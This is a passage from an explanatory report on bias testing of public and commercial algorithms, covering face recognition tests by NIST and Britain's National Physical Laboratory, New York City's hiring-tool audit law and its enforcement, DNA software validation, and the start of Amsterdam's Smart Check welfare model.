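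NIST's first large study of demographic differences, in December 2019, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers. False positives (wrong matches) were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. When algorithms compared one photograph with another, false positive rates were generally highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Many algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. False negatives (missed matches) varied much less. A few of the most accurate algorithms for searching large databases had no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so the problem isn't inevitable.

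Large gaps remain even among very accurate products. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites a finding from the Federation of American Scientists about the top performer as of March 2025. That product's false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The regions and age bands are the ones NIST uses. The ratio compares the worst group with the best, and both rates could be low. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800. That might not matter much for unlocking a phone, but a police force that compares each face with millions of photographs has far more chances to make a mistake.

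NIST can't make a company submit its software, make a police force buy the version that did well, or choose the threshold officers use.

### Searches of British custody photographs

British police can search about 19 million photographs taken of people at police stations. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security or doorbell camera, and the software returns a list of similar faces from the Police National Database. Police call this retrospective face recognition because it happens after the event, whereas live systems scan people as they walk past. Police run around 25,000 retrospective searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales.

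Home Office tests after an upgrade in 2021 showed early signs of bias. They found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The government later commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute.

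The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested version 5.5 of a product from the German company Cognitec. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and film extras and some police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 police photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained the volunteer's own photograph, so the software should have found it. In another 3,914 it did not, so any match was false. The table shows how often the software found the right person, then the share of searches in each group that returned a match when the volunteer was not in the database.

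| Threshold | Right person found | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

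With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. A buyer who saw only that result would have missed how much false positives varied between groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. It was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41. The difference between Black men and Black women was as striking as the one between races, and a test by race alone would not have shown it.

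The exact ratios are uncertain because the test included only 60 Black women and the White rate rests on very few errors. "A hundred times" could easily have been fifty or several hundred, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap itself. The laboratory had also found something similar in another company's product, NEC's NeoFace, in 2023. Computer Weekly reported that false positives in live use showed a significant racial imbalance only at lower thresholds.

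A false match harms somebody in the database, who may become a suspect because they look like the person in the uploaded picture. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity, so who is harmed also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the pattern of recent arrests. Black women would be about 1% of the people searched for and 9% of the false top matches. Asian men would be 7% and 27%, and White men 69% and 29%. Because White men would still be the largest group among the false top matches, the laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

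Real searches are harder than the test. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp, and the real database is about a hundred times as large, so it contains many more strangers who could be mistaken for the suspect.

### Police raise the threshold, then lower it

The Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) said in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, that the Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024 and told ministers in October. According to Wilding and Boffey, police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month.

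Police forces had complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. In documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the council acknowledged that the change reduced bias by race, age and sex but said it had badly damaged "operational effectiveness". Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable responsible for the database, told DESIblitz that the council had not taken the reversal lightly and wanted "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm".

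This is a serious argument, because some of the lost matches were probably the right people. But the figures of 56% and 14% are the shares of searches that returned anybody, including those that returned only strangers. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches. Police lost three quarters of their results, probably both because blurred street pictures give lower scores even to the right person and because many of the old results had been wrong. The police could have measured each effect by checking a sample of solved cases at both thresholds, but the figures that Wilding and Boffey reported don't include such a check.

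The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office did say that "at the operational setting" the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. If the Home Office was referring to those results, police used a setting at which the software's false positive rate for Black women in the test was about 10% or higher. The Home Office described this as a greater likelihood of error "in a limited set of circumstances".

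Police had other ways to reduce the bias. A threshold of 0.85 might have been a reasonable compromise, at least for clear pictures. They could also have asked for newer software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported that Cognitec had reached version 5.9, and a company manager said the upgrades since 5.5 had significantly reduced bias.

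### Do human checks make up for the bias?

The Home Office's main defence is that software never decides whom to arrest. A trained operator looks at the results, an investigator checks them again, and both must treat a match as a lead that needs other evidence. If these checks work, a false match does little harm to an innocent person. As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

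However, people are not very good at this task. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White and colleagues reported that the Australian passport officers they tested accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else. A database search makes the task harder because the software picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect.

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches, including whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead. Some acted without looking for enough other evidence, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action.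 Officers also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

CaraComp, citing the same inspection, reports that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, that 74% returned at least one possible match, and that officers didn't always record their use of the software. Because the records are incomplete, the absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that none occurred. A person police questioned and released might never learn that the software had suggested their name.

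### What happened after publication

The Home Office published the laboratory's findings on 4 December 2025, about 21 months after it first received them. The next day the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard about the bias only the previous week. The ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Preston, Lowe and colleagues, writing on behalf of the local officials who oversee police forces, said in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

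The ICO has since audited five forces' use of face recognition and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police had already paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. A force that learns of bias can therefore stop using a system while it investigates, though live cameras may be easier to give up than a national database that every force uses.

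For custody photographs, the police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) covers the laboratory's test of this replacement. The ministry says police can use it at settings with no significant differences between groups. The ministry had expected the new algorithm to be in operation in 2026. In November 2026, the Home Office promised in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could start introducing it in 2027, about three years after the first warning.

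### What outside testers need

Raji and Buolamwini needed only customer accounts and public photographs for their tests. Hardly anyone outside government could have tested the British system, because testing it required both the software and a large set of police photographs. The laboratory had these only because the Home Office had commissioned the work. NIST depends on companies that want a good ranking to show customers. These approaches don't help outsiders test a product like the one in Axon's body camera trial unless the company or the police agree to share the data.

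An outside test also needs a standard set in advance. The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if differences between groups are absent, statistically insignificant or "inconsequential" for the people concerned. The last criterion is reasonable in principle, but it lets a police force argue that any difference is inconsequential because officers check the results. The laboratory did not test the officers. A maximum false positive rate for every group, at the threshold police use, would be much harder to dispute.

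Control over publication also mattered. Buolamwini and Gebru gave the companies advance notice, but the companies couldn't stop the paper. By contrast, the Home Office decided when the public would see the British results. William Webster, the official who monitors police use of biometrics and cameras, told Wilding and Boffey that meaningful oversight requires timely publication of relevant research. By then police had been using the database search for over a decade. Verma and colleagues warn that external audits generally have this weakness, since harm can spread before a system already in use is fixed.

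Publicity works best on companies that can lose customers. IBM and Microsoft could lose theirs to competitors in the same table, but people in a police database can't switch to another, so their protection has to come from law. British public bodies already have a duty to give "due regard" to equality, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached it by not properly checking live face recognition for racial or sex bias. But the duty only governs how a police force makes a decision, so a force that knows about the bias and records its reasons might lawfully continue using the technology.

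The government now plans to require independent bias tests for any such technology that police use, and to create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would decide whether a particular use is acceptable, which powers would be written into the law itself, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise.

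## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City has required independent bias tests of some hiring software since July 2023, while Britain is still planning to require them for police face recognition. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, calls the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers have since collected the audits that employers published, and state officials have examined how the city enforced the law.

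### What employers must do

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) requires bias audits of "automated employment decision tools". These programs use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to score, classify or make a recommendation about a job applicant or an employee seeking promotion. The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Employers and employment agencies are responsible for complying, even though most employers rent their tools from software companies.

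An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out how the audit works. The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for men and women, for each of seven racial and ethnic groups, and for each combination of sex and race. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor finds the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, and divides it by the highest group's share.

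The employer must post a summary on its website with the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, the source of the data, and the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

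Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio that a hiring tool must meet. In one of the agency's examples, an employer uses a tool to score applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of the 16 Hispanic men score above the median, but only three of the 12 Asian women do, so the Asian women's impact ratio is 0.25/0.75 = 0.33. That is far below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule, but under Local Law 144 the employer can keep using the tool once it has published the figure and sent the notices. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant can sue under them.

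### How the law's scope narrowed

An early draft of the bill would have required employers to audit their tools for every kind of discrimination the law forbids, according to Government Technology. The version the council passed in November 2021 covers only race, ethnicity and sex. An audit of the hypothetical CV screener described earlier would therefore show the ratio of 0.85 for women but not the ratio of 0.70 for women aged 40 and over.

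The agency then spent more than a year writing the rules, and the city postponed enforcement twice, Quartz reported. Most of the argument was about the words "substantially assist". Under the final rule, the law applies when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Suppose two shops rent the same CV-scoring software. One gives the score half the weight in its decisions and splits the rest between a phone call and references, so it needs an audit. The other doesn't need one because it gives the score and the phone call equal weight. An applicant with a low score might have almost no chance at either shop.

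At a public hearing in January 2023, seven of the ten speakers said the agency's reading of the law was too narrow, according to HR Brew's *NYC’s bill to regulate automated hiring software faces challenges* (2023). Selvena Brooks-Powers, a council member who had voted for the law, pointed out that people always play some part in hiring. Rafael Espinal of the Freelancers Union said the limited scope would make the law "practically useless". Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, thought few employers would admit to being covered, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the admission in a class action. He told Government Technology that "any company would be stupid" to set up its hiring in a way the law covered.

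Employers complained too, telling Gothamist that they didn't know which tools qualified and that the new duties strained their resources. In a comment on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital group NYU Langone wrote that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year and could not process them without data analytics. It feared that waiting ten business days after each notice would leave wards short of nurses. This is a fair concern for any employer with urgent vacancies, but the final rule lets employers post the notice on their careers page in advance, which probably avoids most of the delay.

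Another commenter argued that the city was regulating the wrong thing. He wrote that recruiters often reject a CV after a few seconds, for reasons they never record, which may include the applicant's name or school. Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to audit those decisions. If audits are expensive or embarrassing, some employers could go back to human screening that is more biased and harder to check. This is one of the better arguments against the law, though it better supports extending audits to human recruiters.

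The agency made some changes that critics wanted. It widened its technical definition of AI and required auditors to report how many applicants they had left out because their sex or race was unknown. But it kept the narrow meaning of "substantially assist". Under the law, the notice must "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process", but the rule adds that employers don't have to provide one. An applicant who objects to the tool may therefore have no choice but to apply elsewhere. According to Fortune (2023), Alexandra Givens, the president of Scherer's organisation, worried that other places would copy the law when they should be asking for much more.

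### A search of 391 employers

Wright's team tested whether a job applicant could find employers' audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, mostly firms that had hired Cornell graduates, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students recorded anything that might be an audit or a notice, and the researchers checked these findings. The researchers also wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed, and found two more audits this way.

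| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring in New York City at the time | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not hiring there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for an audit, often without finding one. One employer published an audit under a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

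The search found nothing for some 95% of employers, but this doesn't prove that they were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. An employer may not use a hiring tool, or may use one without knowing about the law. It may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or be looking for an auditor. It may have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, sent its notices by email, or put the documents where nobody thinks to look. Some of these are violations and others are lawful, but an outsider can't tell which applies.

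The researchers call this "null compliance". The term describes a gap in public knowledge and doesn't imply that the employer did anything wrong. Much of the problem comes from the law's narrow scope. Coverage depends on how much weight an employer's recruiters give to a score, which only the employer knows. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them, and nobody outside those companies could check.

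Some evidence suggests that employers hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But when members of the same research group interviewed auditors, some said that many hiring tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then refused to post it. One employer removed an audit that contained ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the tool.

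An employer may be better off financially if it breaks the law and hides a bad audit. By Wright and colleagues' calculation, the fines come to at most $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500), and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A published ratio of 0.6 would help the people suing. The product teams who avoided collecting data on race also feared creating evidence against their own company, but here the law requires that evidence.

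### What the published audits contain

The fullest study of the audits is *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025). Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has campaigned for stricter rules. The team searched for 18 months and collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. About 2% of the 500 largest US companies by revenue had posted an audit.

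At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. In the Cornell sample, 2.3% of ratios were low, but that is a share of individual ratios, not of audits. An audit with every group in the agency's example contains 23 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low and they were distributed randomly, about 42% of such audits would include at least one.

Many of the groups are small, and chance alone can push a small group's ratio below 0.8, so the 53% doesn't show that half of the tools are biased. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths of the White rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

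A more worrying problem is that some audits had little to do with the employers that posted them. The rule lets several employers combine their data, which sensibly allows a firm with few applicants to have a meaningful audit, but it can hide what any one employer does. For example, a vendor might pool data on 5,000 men and 5,000 women from many employers and find that the tool advanced half of each group. If one employer supplied 50 of the women and rejected all of them, the published ratio for women would still be exactly 1, and that employer could post it on its website as its own audit.

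Gerchick and colleagues usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose audit they were reading. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analysis. The rule allows this as long as each employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool before.

An auditor may also use "test data", meaning any data other than records from real use, if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. Cen and Alur warn in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that different ways of building the test data can give very different results. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. With random scores, about half of every large group will score above the median, so the impact ratios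 will be close to 1 whatever the hiring tool does. Another report's test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Even with real data, the median can be the wrong place to measure. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 1. But the employer has time to interview only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 16 of them are men. The selection rate for interviews is then 0.16 for men and 0.04 for women, a ratio of 0.25. The rule doesn't require the auditor to report this figure. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores, which would reveal the disparity wherever the employer set the cutoff.

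Many of the audits also had simpler faults. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the rule's definition because each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. In 86%, the researchers couldn't find when the employer began using the tool, a date the law requires employers to publish. Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, so the earlier results disappeared.

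### Applicants of unknown race or sex

The biggest gap in the data is missing information about applicants' race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Auditors must count them but leave them out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. Let n be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, s the number of those whom the tool selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belong to this group, its true selection rate must satisfy

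s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all of the unknown applicants, and the upper limit if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the highest selection rate of any group gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose that group A has a selection rate of 0.5, which stays fixed throughout the table. Group B has 200 known applicants, of whom the tool selected 90. Another 100 applicants did not have a known group.

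| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | Group B's selection rate | Ratio to group A |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 90/200 = 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All in B, none selected | 90/300 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| All in B, all selected | 190/300 = 0.63 | 1.27 |
| 50 in B, none of them selected | 90/250 = 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 50 in B, all of them selected | 140/250 = 0.56 | 1.12 |

The published ratio of 0.90 is above the four-fifths threshold, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. At 1.27, group B would have the highest selection rate, and A's ratio would be 0.5/0.63, or about 0.79. The audit is therefore consistent with a tool that fails the four-fifths rule for B, one that fails it for A, and one that selects both groups at the same rate.

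When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the real audits that gave enough information, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are very unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Neither figure estimates how many tools fail the rule.

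Much of this uncertainty is avoidable. The tool assessed the unknown applicants too, so the employer should know how many it selected. If it selected 45 of the 100, B's rate would be 135/300 = 0.45 even if all of them belonged to B, and its ratio would still be 0.90. If it selected only ten, the ratio could be 0.67. The rule doesn't require auditors to publish this number, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws should. Publishing it would take almost no effort and would rule out many of the extreme cases, though it wouldn't show which groups the unknown applicants belonged to.

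An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids alarming ratios based on a handful of people, but it mostly excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, whom the audits then can't protect. In the Cornell study, employers omitted 20% of the impact ratios for this reason. Combining several years of data for these groups might produce usable ratios.

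### What state auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a report (2024-N-6) on how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years. The low number might mean that employers were complying with the law, or that complaining was difficult. To test how easy it was to complain, the Comptroller's staff made 12 calls to the city's telephone helpline, and only three reached the right agency, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, from a technology company's blog. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State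 Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

A better helpline alone would not produce many more complaints. On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people to report an employer that used a tool without an audit, a published summary or a notice. But an applicant who received no notice has little reason to suspect that the employer used a tool. The patients whom the hospital risk score left out likewise had little reason to suspect that a tool was involved.

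The agency had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, none of them proved, involving matters such as auditors' independence, the data they used and where employers had posted the results. The agency had a workbook for such investigations but hadn't used it, and it hadn't consulted the city's own technology experts. The 32 companies came from Cornell's and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers with public audits. Those lists left out companies that had published nothing, which are surely more likely to be breaking the law.

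The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, closer checks of the audits, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where needed. But it refused to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

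These refusals undermine the reply, because the agency couldn't expect to see widespread violations if it relied on a complaints system that hardly worked. *Null Compliance* reports that the law doesn't let the agency investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it does. The Comptroller's reading seems more likely to be right, because Local Law 144 lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct "any violation" and doesn't require a complaint first.

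Timko and Schmidt give a detailed account of the agency's reply, but they work for DCI Consulting. DCI sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied. Both DCI and the law firms that write about enforcement gain business when employers expect it to become stricter. Their summaries of the main findings agree, and Cunningham and Witt (2026), who are employment lawyers too, also describe significant gaps in enforcement.

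### New leadership in 2026

Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took charge of the agency in early 2026, after it wrote that reply. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given the agency more money and staff, and it has a new division for research and data analysis. The law firm names algorithmic decisions as one of Levine's priorities and advises companies to list their hiring tools before the agency contacts them.

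This partly removes the old excuse of limited resources. But the agency may not spend its resources on hiring tools, since most of the initiatives that WilmerHale lists concern prices, subscriptions and customer service. As an early test, the agency could ask vendors of popular hiring software for the names of their New York customers, then ask the customers that have posted no audit how they use the scores. Some vendors might resist, but the answers would help the agency distinguish customers that don't have to post an audit from those that are breaking the law.

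The New York City Council also passed a law in 2026 ordering a study of how the city's use of automated hiring tools and other algorithms affects municipal employees. The law requires a report with recommendations, but the study isn't a bias audit.

### Audits that meet a standard but miss its purpose

Stricter enforcement would lead to more audits, but they might still be poor. An audit based on random scores could satisfy the rule if the employer had too little real data and explained how the auditor generated the scores. Researchers use the term "audit washing" to describe using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look sound.

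Some companies have made strong claims about their audits under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result in green. One auditor said tools had "passed" even though the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. These claims may be sincere, but they would lead applicants and recruiters to think the auditor had established far more than the data could show.

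Something similar has happened with software that US crime laboratories use to analyse DNA. Crime scene samples often contain DNA from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the sample is if the suspect contributed to it with how probable it is if the suspect did not. A jury may convict someone partly on that number. Each laboratory is supposed to test the software on its own equipment before using it, and a national standard, ASB 018, has described since 2020 what the test should include.

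*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five public reports of such tests, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Florida and Maryland. The standard is meant to make laboratories find out where the software fails and stop using it on samples of that kind. All five reports could count as compliant, but none set such limits based on the failures observed.

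One reason is that the software needs an analyst to estimate how many people contributed to the sample. In one of New York's tests, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people. But the laboratories in Florida and Maryland gave the software the correct number when they measured its accuracy, so their results assume a more accurate estimate than a court is likely to get. In the Maryland laboratory's tests, the software wrongly pointed to people who had not contributed to a sample as often as 1.3% of the time, and missed real contributors as often as 16% of the time. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not stated beforehand what it expected.

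Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, but a laboratory can do both without measuring how often analysts' mistakes lead to wrong results. It also requires a "sufficient" number of tests without defining "sufficient".

Their conclusion depends on a deliberately generous reading of the standard. An accreditation body might read it more strictly and reject some of the reports. Three of the five reports were written before the standard existed, and only Maryland's claimed to meet it. The study is therefore good evidence that the standard permits weak tests, but not that it caused them. Two of the study's five authors often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software.

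The two sets of rules fail in opposite ways. ASB 018 has an ambitious purpose but vague instructions, while Local Law 144 has precise instructions, down to the formula for the impact ratio, but the formula measures only part of the problem and nobody has to act on the result. Judges can at least exclude DNA results, and federal judges have refused to admit some because the samples were outside the range that the laboratory had tested. But another federal court counted compliance with standards, including those of the body behind ASB 018, in favour of admitting DNA evidence, so a weak test can help convict someone.

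### Proposals for a stronger law

Several fixes would be fairly easy. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the agency before using a tool, in a standard format that includes the tool's version number, and that the agency keep all the audits on a public website. Researchers would no longer spend hundreds of hours searching for audits, and employers couldn't quietly replace old ones. Gerchick and colleagues also want laws to cover more groups, such as disabled and pregnant applicants, and to give auditors better access to the systems they test.

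A register would still miss employers that say the law doesn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues would therefore extend the law to every tool that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. This would probably do more than any other change, because an outsider could then tell from a vendor's customer list which employers needed an audit. It would also cover many employers whose recruiters barely look at the scores. Their cheapest option might be to switch the scores off, which seems reasonable if nobody needs them.

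A legal minimum for the impact ratio is harder to justify. Wright and colleagues suggest that the law could set one, even a crude one, to give employers a reason to fix a bad tool and not just hide it. But a fixed minimum would penalize employers for chance results in small groups and encourage them to look for data that gave a good ratio. It would also have missed the hospital risk score's bias against Black patients. A better rule might require an employer with a low ratio to show that the result was probably due to chance, or that the tool predicted good work and no fairer tool did so equally well.

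Employers would be more willing to publish bad results if the law protected them from being sued over them. But a rejected applicant may have no other evidence, so full protection would give the public better information while weakening that person's claim. A compromise would be to protect an employer for a short period, and only while it fixes the fault. Illinois instead makes the employer responsible for the result. Since January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt, its amended human rights law has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it. However, applicants may struggle to prove discrimination without the kind of figures that New York requires.

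Local Law 144 has changed the behaviour of at least one company, which told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. The researchers couldn't tell whether the company's applicants were better off, because neither the company nor the city had to measure how its human recruiters treated them. They think the law's most useful result may be that it makes employers measure and discuss what their tools do.

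## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

New York City doesn't require employers to fix a tool that does badly in an audit, or to check whether their human recruiters are fairer. Amsterdam went much further with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city left out sensitive data, measured the bias of both the model and its own staff, corrected the model, and consulted experts and welfare recipients. In a trial on real applicants the model was still biased, and the city abandoned it in November 2023.

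### The childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam was cautious because of what the national tax authority had done. From 2013 the authority scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials who suspected fraud could demand back everything a family had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a small mistake on a form. Over six years the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021.

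Several institutions could have stopped this earlier. Parliament had passed the strict law, and the highest administrative court upheld full repayment until 2019. In 2017, one of the tax authority's lawyers warned that it had treated a group of parents wrongly, and the National Ombudsman criticised it the same year, but the authority continued as before. The data protection regulator did not publish its finding of discrimination until 2020.

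Amnesty International (2023) describes the discriminatory algorithm as one of the causes of the scandal. A score that treated citizens and non-citizens equally would have spread the accusations more evenly, but the repayment rules would still have ruined families.

### How the city designed Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications. Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to use the model to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out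 of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Much of what is known about the project comes from a joint investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the methods, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces the main article. The city gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model as soon as they asked. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote their own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city, and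 it could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for ethnicity such as postcodes. Amsterdam's older scorecard for welfare applicants had included gender, parenthood, education and neighbourhood. Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each fact so that staff can see what raised a score. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

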